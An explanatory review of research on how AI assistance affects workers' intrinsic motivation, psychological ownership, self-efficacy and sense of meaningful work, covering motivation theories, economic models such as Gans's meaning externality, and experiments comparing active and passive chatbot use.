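# How AI Assistance Affects Workers' Motivation and the Meaning of Work: What Studies Have Found

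## Motivation, engagement and meaningful work: what the terms mean and how they are measured

AI assistance changes the quantity and quality of what people produce at work. It can also change how interesting they find the work, whether the result feels like their own, and whether the job seems worth doing. Since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, psychologists, economists and human-computer interaction researchers have studied these changes, mainly among knowledge workers, whose jobs consist largely of writing, analysis and decisions. Their findings often conflict, partly because they have measured different feelings under similar names.

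For example, a manager might write yearly performance reviews for eight people. Without AI, she rereads her notes, decides what mattered that year and looks for honest wording that each person can bear to read. With a chatbot, she pastes in her notes and has a draft within a minute. She may send it on almost unchanged (passive use), or decide what she thinks first and have the chatbot sharpen the wording (active use). By late 2026, she could also give the whole job to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It would collect the year's records and write all eight reviews for her to approve.

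A manager who uses AI to write performance reviews may be glad to lose a chore. She may also feel that the reviews are no longer hers, or come to doubt that she could write one alone. She may well care less about the reviews but like her job better, because she has more time to talk to the people she reviews. A researcher who asked her only one question would catch one of these changes and miss the others.

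### Feelings about a task and feelings about a job

Intrinsic motivation is wanting to do a task because it is interesting or enjoyable, apart from any pay or other reward. Many experimenters measure it with the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* (2022). After a task, participants rate from 1 to 7 how true statements such as "This activity was fun to do" are for them. The full inventory has 45 statements in seven parts, which also cover effort, tension, felt choice and usefulness. Only the part on interest and enjoyment measures intrinsic motivation, so the meaning of a reported change "on the IMI" depends on which part the researchers used.

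Self-efficacy is a person's confidence that they can do a task, and in AI research this usually means doing it without AI. The inventory measures a similar concept, perceived competence, with items such as "I think I am pretty good at this activity." Such items become ambiguous once AI has done some of the work. Our manager could truthfully report that she was satisfied with her performance on a review the chatbot wrote, but a researcher would learn little from that about whether she thinks she could write the next one by herself.

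Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, whoever legally owns it. Pierce, Dirks and Kostova, in *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, describe it as the sense that a thing "is MINE!" and trace it to three sources: controlling the thing, coming to know it closely, and putting oneself into it, perhaps most powerfully by creating it. Questionnaires for ownership differ in what they include. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, a study of AI in team meetings, used one that combines reluctance to share, a sense of accountability and self-efficacy, while another study measures self-efficacy as a separate outcome.

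Task meaning is how significant or worthwhile a person finds a particular task, and work meaning is the same judgement about the job as a whole. In *When AI Does the Work*, the economists Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) measured task meaning by having people rate the task of judging health-campaign slogans from 1 ("not meaningful at all") to 7 ("extremely meaningful"). Steger, Dik and Duffy's *Work as Meaning Inventory* (2012) measures work meaning with statements such as "I have found a meaningful career", also rated on a seven-point scale. A manager who spends a few days a year writing reviews could stop seeing any point in them without changing her view of her career. For the same reason, a twenty-minute online experiment can change task meaning but is very unlikely to change work meaning.

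Work engagement is a state of energy, dedication and absorption at work. In Schaufeli and Bakker's *Work & Well-being Survey (UWES)* (2003), people mark how often they have each of 17 feelings about their job, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). The first is "At my work, I feel bursting with energy" and the second is "I find the work that I do full of meaning and purpose". The second item overlaps with questionnaires about meaningful work, and this overlap alone means that people who score high on those will tend to score somewhat higher on engagement too.

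Job satisfaction is how content people say they are with their job. Survey researchers often measure it with one question. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) uses a typical one from a Finnish national survey: "How satisfied are you with your current job?" The paper distinguishes satisfaction, which is fairly settled, from engagement, which is more energetic. Burnout is lasting exhaustion and detachment caused by work. It is not a clean opposite of engagement, because a person on the way to burnout might well agree with one of Schaufeli and Bakker's engagement items, "It is difficult to detach myself from my job".

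These measures can move in opposite directions, even within one study. In a study by Ghosh and colleagues, 50 participants watched videos of a team leader working with an AI. On average, they rated the leader higher on self-efficacy but lower on accountability when the AI was more competent. Bryson and colleagues found higher engagement among Finnish employees who worked with AI themselves, but no systematic link between AI use and job satisfaction. Neither the engagement result nor the satisfaction result is enough on its own to conclude that AI improves well-being at work or that it makes no difference.

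### Self-determination theory

Two older bodies of theory underlie most of this research. One is self-determination theory, a general account of human motivation developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. In *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (2020), they name three needs that people must satisfy to be motivated and well. Autonomy is a sense of initiative and ownership in what one does. Competence is a feeling of mastery, the sense that one can succeed and grow. Relatedness is a sense of belonging and connection with others.

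A person's need for autonomy can be met even when they have no options, if they accept the value of what they are doing. For example, a manager whose company requires her to write reviews may write them willingly. Someone with many options may still not feel autonomous, because they dislike all of them or feel pressed towards one.

Ryan and Deci also divide motives other than enjoyment into controlled and autonomous ones. A manager may write performance reviews because her own boss will penalize her if she doesn't, or because she would feel guilty. These motives are controlled because she acts under pressure from others or from herself. She may also believe that people deserve a considered judgement of their year, which is an autonomous motive even if she gets no pleasure from the writing. Most actions have several motives. The distinction matters for AI research because a task can be both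 tedious and worthwhile. If a chatbot takes over the drafting, the manager's enjoyment may rise while her sense that the task is worth her time falls, and a questionnaire about enjoyment alone would record an improvement.

In *Self-Determination Theory in Work Organizations*, Deci, Olafsen and Ryan (2017) argue that job design, pay and management style affect motivation largely through the three needs. If so, a new tool would affect motivation to the extent that it changes how autonomous, competent and connected people feel. Ryan and Deci count hundreds of studies that support the theory's main claims in education, and Deci and colleagues report consistent support from workplaces. Deci and Ryan, who founded the theory, co-wrote both reviews, which predate current chatbots. Theorists disagree about whether AI help satisfies or frustrates the three needs.

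### The job characteristics model

Self-determination theory starts from the person. The other theory starts from the job, and it comes with a formula. Hackman and Oldham (1974), in *The Job Diagnostic Survey*, set out to measure how far a job, by its design, motivates the people who do it. They intended the survey for evaluating deliberate redesigns and also for changes that arrive with new technology, so its use on AI is well within its original purpose. They score a job on five dimensions:

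- Skill variety: how many different activities and skills the job requires.
- Task identity: how far the worker completes a whole piece of work, from beginning to end.
- Task significance: how much the job affects the lives or work of other people.
- Autonomy: how much freedom the worker has over scheduling and method.
- Feedback: how clearly the work itself shows the worker how well they are doing.

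In their theory these dimensions act through three states of mind. Skill variety, task identity and task significance make work feel meaningful. Autonomy makes people feel responsible for the results, and feedback lets them know what the results are. Hackman and Oldham held that all three states must be present for the benefits to follow, which are high motivation, satisfaction and quality of work, and low absence and turnover. This is why their formula multiplies:

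Motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Employees rate each dimension from 1 to 7, so the combined score runs from 1 to 343. Because autonomy is a multiplier, a job with the lowest possible autonomy cannot score above 49, however varied and important it is.

The table works the formula for the manager and her reviews. All the scores in it are invented.

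| How she writes the reviews | Skill variety | Task identity | Task significance | Autonomy | Feedback | Motivating potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 180 |
| AI writes the draft | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 80 |
| AI checks her draft | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 210 |

Without AI, the score is (6 + 6 + 6) / 3 × 6 × 5 = 180. When AI writes the draft, she uses fewer skills and no longer does the whole job. She also has less autonomy, because the draft determines much of what the review will contain. The score becomes (3 + 3 + 6) / 3 × 4 × 5 = 80. Task significance stays at 6 because the reviews matter as much as ever to the eight people who receive them. The total still falls by more than half, because the average of the three meaning dimensions and the autonomy score each drop by a third and the formula multiplies them.

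In the last row, she writes the reviews herself in any form she likes, and the AI puts them into the company's format and checks her claims against the year's records. Her work has a little less variety, and she does less of the whole job, but she no longer has to follow the template and she learns immediately where she has been unfair or vague. The result is (5 + 4 + 6) / 3 × 7 × 6 = 210, higher than without AI.

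Small changes in autonomy and feedback affect the combined score more than small changes in the other three dimensions. Starting from a score of 180, losing one point of skill variety lowers it by 10, one point of autonomy by 30 and one point of feedback by 36. Any conclusion about AI will therefore depend largely on how people rate autonomy and feedback, and on whether the scores should be multiplied at all. Oldham, Hackman and Pearce report that the combined score is associated with satisfaction and motivation, but later tests have supported the five separate dimensions better than the rule for multiplying them. It is safer to look at the five scores separately and treat the combined score as a rough summary.

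The totals also depend on the rating scale. Ghosh and colleagues used five-point ratings in their study of AI in meetings, so their maximum is 125 and their totals are not directly comparable with scores from the original survey. (Their article prints the formula with a divisor of 2, but the scores they report fit the usual 3.) The model also applies to whole jobs. The manager's reviews are one task among dozens, so if AI changed nothing else, the score for her job would move much less than the table suggests.

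Hackman and Oldham expected people who strongly want accomplishment and growth at work to respond most to a job with high motivating potential, and thought others might find such a job stressful. The same 100-point drop in a job's motivating potential score could therefore bother one manager and not another.

### Effect sizes and self-reports

Researchers use different rating scales, such as a five-point scale, a seven-point scale or a scale from 0 to 6. To compare results across scales, they divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's answers spread. Suppose people who write reviews without AI rate the task's meaning at 5.0 on average, with an SD of 1.4, and people who write them with AI rate it at 4.3 (these numbers are also invented). The difference is 0.7 points, or 0.5 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the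 average person in the AI group finds the task less meaningful than about 69% of the people in the other group do.

By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Nikolova and colleagues found that task meaning fell by 0.07 SD when they told people that AI had written the slogans, a drop they call small. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size puts the average person below about 53% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

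Detecting an effect of that size takes many people. With 25 in each of two groups, chance alone typically produces a gap of nearly 0.3 SD between their averages. With about 1,800 in each, as in Nikolova and colleagues' two national samples combined, the gap is about 0.03 SD. So a modest effect may well exist even when a small study finds "no significant difference". An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. If AI help raised enjoyment by half an SD for half the workers and lowered it by the same amount for the other half, the average effect would be zero.

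Nearly all the outcomes in this field are self-reports, and with good reason, because interest, meaning and ownership are experiences and the person who has them is the obvious one to ask. But self-reports are an imperfect guide to what people do. The Center for Self-Determination Theory says the correlation between reported interest or effort and actual behaviour is often around 0.4, so each accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the other. It adds that there is "nothing subtle" about the inventory's items. A participant with strong opinions about AI can easily express them when answering a question about fun.

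Researchers get better measurements by asking several questions instead of one, although more than about four adds little. Studies still often measure task meaning and job satisfaction with a single question, as in the surveys by Nikolova and colleagues and by Bryson and colleagues. Hackman and Oldham also supplied a second form on which supervisors or outside observers rate the same job, so researchers can see whether the job has changed or only the worker's view of it.

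Experimenters can also observe behaviour. The classic method is to leave participants alone after a task and see whether they continue when they don't have to. In a 1991 experiment by Ryan, Deci and a colleague, however, participants whose self-esteem was at stake kept going because they felt pressured, and their persistence was unrelated to the interest they reported. The Center therefore advises confidence only where behaviour and self-report agree. Nikolova and colleagues included a behavioural measure in their study by inviting participants, at the end, to write a slogan of their own.

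AI agents make questionnaire items harder to word. The item "I enjoyed doing this activity very much" was written on the assumption that the respondent did the activity. If an agent writes a manager's eight staff reviews and she spends ten minutes approving them, she could be rating those ten minutes or the whole process of reviewing her staff. Unless the researcher specifies which, two managers who feel the same could give opposite answers.

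## Theories of why AI help might raise or lower the value of work

Theorists who expect AI to improve work and those who expect it to make work worse largely agree that a good job offers problems worth solving and some credit for solving them. They disagree about which tasks AI will take, what workers will do with the time it frees, and whether anyone can take pride in work that a machine could have done. AI agents sharpen these disagreements because most of the theories assume that a person still does much of the work.

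### The case for gain

Much knowledge work is dull. A manager writing reviews spends some of her time copying dates into a template and searching old emails for evidence. If AI does that part, her average hour becomes more interesting even though she does nothing new. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) quotes Sven Nyholm and Markus Rüther, who call this kind of AI a "meaning-booster" if the dull work was keeping people from something more meaningful and AI takes it over without also taking the activities they value.

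AI may also make people more capable, which according to self-determination theory would satisfy their need for competence. *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes economists who argue that well-designed tools make expertise more valuable, because experts can do more with it and use it in more places. Their examples include teachers, electricians' assistants and patent examiners.

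AI help might raise the value of work by freeing time for judgement. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents and can use that time to understand what a client wants and to test a strategy. Not every occupation will benefit this way. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect AI to change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs, but they think it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive.

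If the theory that AI help raises the value of work is right, people should enjoy their work more once AI has taken the tasks they dislike, feel more capable, and spend the freed hours on harder or more valued tasks. The improvement should appear in measures of the whole job, such as job satisfaction and work meaning. An experiment that gives people a single twenty-minute task could easily find no gain even if the theory is true, because participants have nothing better to move on to.

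### The case for loss

The same handover can take challenge, control and authorship away from a worker. When a chatbot drafts the manager's reviews, she no longer has to work out what to write about someone who had a mixed year, which was the hard part and perhaps the satisfying one. If a member of her team thanks her for a thoughtful review, she may not know how much of the thanks she deserves. The philosopher John Danaher, in *AI won't steal your job, just make it meaningless*, thinks this loss is a bigger problem than unemployment.

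Concern about workers' control over their work is much older than AI. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) finds it in Karl Marx, who held that factory work alienated people but that the right kind of work helps them flourish. For Marx, the difference seems to be whether workers control what they do. Researchers in this tradition, called labour process theory, study how employers use machinery to divide and direct work. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) cites a result from outside this tradition, by Holm and Lorenz, who found that AI which gives workers orders reduces their autonomy, whatever their skill level.

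Theories that AI help raises the value of work also assume that AI will take over the dull tasks. But employers usually choose which tasks to automate, and they can have a reason to choose the enjoyable ones. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, models workers who like some of their tasks and put unpaid time into them. A firm that pays by the hour can set a minimum time for each task, but it cannot stop workers from spending longer on the ones they like. Automating an enjoyable task is one way to limit that time. Gans calls this reason to automate a "containment motive", and in his model it disappears when the firm pays a salary that properly prices the whole bundle of tasks.

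If the theories that AI help lowers the value of work are right, people who hand over the core of a task should report less interest and less psychological ownership, even when the output improves. They should also put in less voluntary effort. The loss should be greatest for skilled people who enjoyed the task.

### The Lego experiment

Economists' textbook model treats work as a burden that people accept in return for pay, and leaves out meaning. Few economists believe this outside their models. For example, in *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*, Stevenson (2019) expects society to find lost income easier to replace than lost status. Workers are divided. In a survey of 17 advanced economies that Susskind cites, a quarter of adults mentioned their occupation when describing what gives their life meaning. In Britain, almost 40% of people think their work makes no meaningful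 contribution to the world.

Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, measured the monetary value people place on meaningful work. They recruited 40 male Harvard undergraduates to build Bionicles, Lego figures with 40 pieces each. Each student worked alone and earned $2.00 for the first figure, $1.89 for the second, and 11 cents less each time, down to 2 cents for the twentieth and any after it. The students' only decision was when to stop.

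Half the students saw their finished figures pile up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took apart each finished figure while the student built the next, then handed back the same pieces. The researchers named this the Sisyphus condition, after the king in Greek myth who rolls a boulder uphill forever. Both groups had the same pay, instructions and figures.

Students who could see their figures accumulate built 10.6 on average and earned $14.40, while those in the Sisyphus group built 7.2 and earned $11.52. The median student in the first group kept going until the pay fell to $1.01 a figure. The median student in the Sisyphus group stopped at $1.40, so it took about 40% more pay per figure to keep students doing visibly pointless work.

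In a companion experiment, Ariely and colleagues paid 104 MIT students to find pairs of the letter "s" on sheets of random letters, again paying less for each successive sheet. Some students wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. They completed 9.03 sheets on average. Students completed 6.77 when the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking, and 6.34 when the experimenter shredded them immediately. Ignoring people's work discouraged them nearly as much as destroying it, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two. The students whose sheets were shredded could also have cheated without any risk, so a simple economic model predicts that they would complete the most.

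Among students in the Lego study whose figures piled up, those who built their first figure faster went on to build more (a correlation of 0.45). The researchers found no such link in the Sisyphus group. If other work follows the same pattern, an AI tool that speeds people up but makes their work feel pointless may not increase their output much.

The participants were small groups of students at two elite universities who spent one session on tasks they would never have chosen. A bigger problem is that the Lego experimenter destroyed the product, whereas AI leaves the product intact and takes over part of the making. The experiment shows that people do less when their work has no visible point or when nobody acknowledges it. It would apply to AI if colleagues stopped acknowledging good work because they assumed a chatbot had done it, or if people wrote reports that only another AI would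 read. It does not show whether people mind when their work is useful and appreciated but a machine could have done it.

### Gans's model of meaning and automation

*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who value both producing something useful and knowing that it depends on them. In the model, a machine that could credibly replace them doesn't make their work less useful, but it weakens their sense of being needed, even if the firm keeps them. The Go champion Lee Sedol gave a similar reason when he retired in 2019, three years after losing to the program AlphaGo. He said he could no longer be the best, even as the top human player.

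To illustrate the model, suppose a translator's work is worth $300 a day to her publisher. She would want $280 a day for an equally demanding job that meant nothing to her. She values the usefulness of her translations at $30 a day and being needed at $50, so she will do this job for $200 a day, which leaves the publisher $100.

A developer shows in public that a machine can translate books almost as well as a human translator. The value the translator puts on being needed drops from $50 to $20, even though the publisher has not bought the machine and her working day has not changed.

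| | Value of being needed | Her pay | Change in how well off she is | What the publisher keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | $50 | $200 | – | $100 |
| After it, if wages adjust fully | $20 | $230 | $0 | $70 |
| After it, if wages adjust partly | $20 | $210 | −$20 | $90 |

If she can easily find another job, the publisher has to raise her pay by the full $30 to keep her. She is then as well off as before, and the publisher bears the loss. If changing jobs is difficult, the publisher may be able to keep her with a raise of $10, and she bears the other $20. Someone who looked only at employment and pay would see in both cases that she kept her job and got a raise, and would miss that she was worse off in the second.

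Now suppose the machine produces translations worth $270 a day to the publisher and costs $190 a day to run, leaving $80 before any licence fee. Before the demonstration, the developer could not have sold the machine at any price, because the publisher kept $100 a day by employing the translator. Afterwards, if wages adjust fully, the publisher keeps only $70 a day by employing her, so it will pay up to $10 a day for a licence. The developer has gained a customer by making human work less rewarding, without improving the machine.

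Gans calls this effect a "meaning externality". An externality is a cost that one party imposes on others without paying for it. The publisher and developer together now make $80 a day from work that used to bring the publisher $100, so a profitable product has left society poorer. The loss is larger if the translator doesn't find another job just as good. With the partial adjustment in the last row, she keeps her job because, without the full raise, she still leaves the publisher with $90, more than the machine would.

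The same numbers illustrate the difference between quality and salience. If the developer improves the machine until its translations are worth $310 a day, the publisher has $120 to gain and would switch even if the translator felt as needed as ever. The improvement creates real value. WRKdefined's *The Quiet Erosion*, a summary of the model, explains salience as how strongly workers perceive that a machine could replace them. If the developer only advertises more, the translator may stop feeling needed altogether. At full adjustment, her pay would rise to $250 and the publisher would keep $50, but readers would not get better books.

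The size of these effects depends on how much people value being needed, which a theoretical model cannot determine. Most workers already know that another person could do their job, so Gans's effect can be large only if being replaceable by a machine hurts more than being replaceable by a colleague. That is plausible for a translator who was proud of a rare skill, since a machine makes the skill available to everybody at once, but much less plausible for someone who took the job mainly for the salary. The slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues found only a small drop in task meaning, but its participants did not write slogans for a living.

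### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm, whose argument Scripter sets out in detail, raise a similar worry on philosophical grounds. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, how far the person caused it, how much effort or time it took, and how freely the person took it on. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three but seldom affects the last. Since achievement is part of what makes work meaningful, people can keep their jobs and still suffer an "achievement gap".

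The size of the achievement gap depends on the worker's role. Workers may supervise machines, maintain them or follow their orders. Danaher and Nyholm worry most about those who follow orders, such as warehouse staff whose scanners direct them from shelf to shelf. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) concludes from this debate that full automation is almost certain to reduce the sense of achievement in a task, while the effect of partial automation depends on what workers still contribute and how much autonomy they keep.

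Scripter accepts that automation creates some achievement gaps, but he objects to the stronger claim that workers will have fewer chances of achievement overall. He argues that nobody has shown that automation destroys more of these chances than it creates, and he describes two ways it could create them.

In an "achievement spread", AI automates part of a larger task, which lets less skilled people do better at the whole. Scripter's example is a rural doctor whose diagnostic tool catches a cancer that she would have missed. The diagnosis is no longer her achievement, but her patient lives. In an "achievement swap", automation frees time for other demanding tasks. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had replaced difficult, tedious calculation with difficult, enjoyable modelling. When cash machines took over counting banknotes, bank tellers moved towards advising customers.

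Scripter tests his own argument with an imaginary case, the Techno-Healers, in which a new device lets ordinary people cure any disease with a touch. Nobody would call their cures achievements, because they take no effort. He argues that medical AI is different, at least for now, because diagnosis serves the larger aim of healing, the rest of a doctor's work is still hard, and one doctor's success does not diminish another's.

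That answer is weaker for AI agents than for diagnostic tools. An agent that handles a whole case, from the first records to the treatment plan, removes some of the hard tasks that were supposed to keep the job challenging. Many knowledge workers also compete with one another, and a designer who bids for contracts gains little from a tool that also improves every rival's designs. Under the spread argument, the patient's survival counts as the doctor's achievement, although she may have caused less of it and worked less hard for it. By the criteria that Scripter borrows from Danaher and Nyholm, total achievement could rise or fall. His evidence that it rises is also weak, consisting of a venture capitalist's forecast about medicine, an economist's letter and the history of cash machines.

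Scripter is more convincing about the warehouse. Choosing a route between shelves was never much of an achievement, and the work is still physically hard. But the staff have lost control over their movements and are under constant surveillance. One worker told a researcher that eight hours can feel like 24. Scripter calls this an "autonomy gap", which fits well with Holm and Lorenz's finding about AI that gives orders. A manager who mistook it for an achievement gap might respond with contests and awards, which do nothing to give workers back control.

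Danaher and Nyholm's argument is therefore stronger for the doctor than for their own example. Diagnosing a patient or writing an honest review takes skill and effort, and a worker can lose that achievement while keeping her formal authority. The manager who supervises an agent contributes little to the result if the agent decides what each review contains, even though she appears to have the best of the three roles.

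Management scholars tend to look for the conditions under which technology adds meaning to work. According to IESE Insight, from a Spanish business school, technology is more likely to do so when an organization uses it to enhance workers rather than replace them, and when it deepens contact between people rather than merely generating tasks. Workers with job security, more education and an entrepreneurial outlook also tend to find more meaning. Nyholm himself, in work with other colleagues that Scripter cites, suggests that robotic help could leave radiologists more time for their patients. If these scholars are right, the gains should go mainly to people who already have good jobs.

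### Observations that would separate the theories

Comparing people's average enjoyment of work with and without AI does little to show which theories are right, because both sides can explain either a rise or a fall. A more useful experiment would ask people which parts of their job they like, then randomly assign AI to a liked part or a disliked one. If AI help raises the value of work, people should feel better about the whole job when AI takes a part they dislike. If they feel less ownership even then, authorship matters to them separately from enjoyment.

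Researchers should also record how workers spend the time AI saves them. An achievement swap requires that workers use that time for something harder or more valuable. If they use it to check AI output or produce more of the same, no swap has taken place, even if they say they are satisfied.

Gans's model can be tested without letting anyone use AI. Researchers could show some workers a convincing demonstration of a machine that does their job, leave the others uninformed, and ask everyone for the lowest pay they would accept to keep working. If Gans is right, the workers who saw the machine should ask for more. If only challenge and control matter, the two groups should ask for the same, because their work hasn't changed. Researchers could also tell a third group that a skilled person elsewhere can do the job, to test whether the effect is specific to machines. WRKdefined expects the first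 signs in companies to be trouble recruiting and keeping staff, before any jobs disappear.

An experimenter could separate the effects of achievement and autonomy by giving all participants the same AI suggestions but letting only half of the participants overrule them. The experimenter could test the explanation from the Lego experiment by varying whether anyone reads the finished work while keeping the AI's share of the work the same.

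The hardest comparison, between Danaher and Nyholm's theory and Scripter's, would require following the same people for two or three years while agents took over more and more of their tasks. If Danaher and Nyholm are right, people's sense of achievement should fall from the start, roughly in step with the share of the work agents do. If Scripter is right, it should hold steady or rise while people still have demanding tasks to move to, and fall only when those run out.

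## Experiments comparing people who work with and without AI

In a typical experiment on AI and motivation, researchers recruit a few hundred people online, randomly assign some of them to work with a chatbot, and ask everyone afterwards how the task felt. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. For example, they may find writing harder or care less about the task, which could make them enjoy it less with or without AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the AI.

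Several researchers add a second task that everyone does without AI. They question people after each task to learn how they feel while they have help and what happens when they go back to working alone. For example, our manager might draft three reviews with a chatbot and then write a condolence note to a colleague without it. How she feels about the note could depend on whether she used the chatbot for the reviews.

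### Noy and Zhang's experiment

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including managers, marketers and grant writers, a few months after ChatGPT's launch. Everyone first completed, unaided, a writing task typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Then half signed up for ChatGPT and could use it on the next task. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor, so that both groups had to sign up for something.

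Eighty percent of the people offered ChatGPT used it. This group finished 40% faster, and professionals who graded the work without knowing who had used AI rated its texts 18% higher. People with ChatGPT also enjoyed the task more, by 0.47 standard deviations. Their self-efficacy rose by 0.19 standard deviations, but the margin of error just included zero.

Noy and Zhang call the first of these results "job satisfaction", but they measured it by asking how much people had enjoyed the task they had just finished. They measured self-efficacy by asking how skilled and effective people had felt during the task, which is different from how confident they would feel without AI.

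The rise in enjoyment supports the view that AI improves people's experience of work, but it came mostly from use that would now be considered passive. A third of the people offered ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited. About half said they had edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text.

The differences between the groups had disappeared two weeks later and were still absent after two months. Noy and Zhang concluded that the effects came from people using the technology for the first time, which is plausible because 68% of the ChatGPT group had never used it before.

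But the follow-up is weak evidence that the pleasure wears off. By then everyone was back in their own job, and 34% of the original ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, against 18% of the others. If using ChatGPT still gave people as much pleasure as in the experiment, a 16-point gap in use would produce a difference of only about 0.1 SD between the groups. With about 200 people in each group, chance alone typically produces a difference that large.

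### Returning to unaided work

Wu, Liu and colleagues ran four studies with more than 3,500 participants, which they describe in *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* (2025), a *Harvard Business Review* article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership. Participants did office tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT on the first task and worked alone on the second, while others worked alone on both, according to Braun's *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (2025).

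AI improved the work. Performance reviews written with it were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when people moved on to a different task without AI, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average across the studies and their boredom rose by 20%. Both measures stayed about the same for people who had worked alone throughout. AI users also felt less in control during the first task, but their sense of control recovered once they worked alone.

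Percentage changes in questionnaire scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the starting score. Suppose people rate their motivation at 4.5 out of 7 and their boredom at 2.5 (invented numbers). An 11% fall in motivation and a 20% rise in boredom are then both changes of about half a point, and the change in boredom looks larger only because boredom starts lower. Without the standard deviations, readers also cannot tell from the percentages whether the effects are small or large by the usual rule of thumb.

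Motivation fell when people regained control, which is a problem for a simple version of self-determination theory in which AI lowers motivation only by taking control away. Wu and colleagues suggest that AI removes the most demanding part of a task, which is often the interesting part. That could explain why an assisted task feels dull, but it less easily explains why the next task does, when workers do the demanding part themselves again.

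Wu and colleagues compared working with AI to working without it, and Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) also compared two ways of using it. According to the Penn State news article *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, Lee, Yin and colleagues recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management, and gave them writing tasks that suited their jobs. They randomly assigned each person to write the first text alone, work on it together with AI (active use), or copy and paste what the AI produced (passive use). Everyone then wrote a second text alone. The session took 20 to 30 minutes.

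Active users gave answers close to those of people who wrote alone. The table compares passive users with people who wrote both texts alone.

| Measure | After the first task | After the second task, which everyone did alone |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological ownership | Nearly 20% lower | Not among the losses that persisted |
| Self-efficacy | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Meaning | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
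| Enjoyment | Higher | Fell sharply |
| Satisfaction with the result | Higher (the larger of these two gains was 29%) | 21% lower |

It makes sense that ownership did not stay low, since participants wrote the second text themselves. The researchers call their meaning measure "work meaningfulness", but people answered it after writing one short text, so it is probably closer to task meaning.

Passive users had more fun but felt less capable. A company that surveyed its staff about enjoyment in the first week of a new AI tool could therefore get favorable results while their confidence was falling. Active use also prevented most of the later drop in satisfaction, though active users still had to do much of the writing themselves and presumably saved less time.

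Passive use of AI can make a task less enjoyable. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people who wrote argumentative essays from content generated by ChatGPT enjoyed the writing less than people who wrote alone or used ChatGPT only for editing. The type of task may matter, because people arguing for an opinion may want to find their own words, while a human resources officer announcing a new parking policy probably just wants to finish the email.

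### Lasting damage or a contrast effect

The drop after AI use has two possible explanations. Relying on AI may do lasting damage, so that people come to like their work less and trust themselves less. The drop may instead be a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience against the one just before it. Ordinary work would then feel slow and dull for a while after an easy task.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people normally rate the pleasure of writing an email at 4.5 out of 7, but rate it at 4.0 just after an AI has written one for them. The rating should be back at 4.5 the next morning if the cause is contrast, but still 4.0 if it is damage. An experimenter who asks only once, ten minutes after the AI is taken away, will record 4.0 in both cases.

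The contrast between one task and the next explains the results for enjoyment and satisfaction well. In the study by Lee and colleagues, passive users had the easiest first task and the largest fall afterwards, while active users, for whom the change was smaller, largely avoided this. Contrast also explains why motivation dropped in the studies by Wu and colleagues even though participants' sense of control recovered. It may account for part of the enjoyment gain in Noy and Zhang's study, because participants used ChatGPT straight after writing unaided for about 26 minutes.

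The lasting losses of self-efficacy and meaning are harder to explain as a contrast effect, because passive users already rated both lower while they had the AI, so there was no earlier high to contrast with. But people can also compare the quality of their work. A person who has just submitted a polished AI text may find her own next paragraph clumsy and feel less capable until she forgets the comparison. That would also be a contrast effect, and it could fade just as quickly.

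Yin suggests instead that passive users see for themselves that AI can do the task and might replace them. This resembles Gans's idea that workers value being needed. If Yin is right, the loss of meaning may not fade, because people don't forget what they have seen. However, the active users also saw what the AI could do and lost little sense of meaning, and most professionals in 2026 already know that a chatbot can write an email. Handing over the whole task probably mattered more than learning that the AI could do it.

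In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured whether people kept trying, rather than relying on questionnaires. In their first experiment, online participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem and lost nothing by getting one wrong, so skipping one suggests they didn't care to try.

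People who had lost the AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could easily pass that test without knowing fractions. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and 6 of the 191 in the group with it. The group without AI was therefore left with people who could do fractions, while the AI group may have included some who couldn't.

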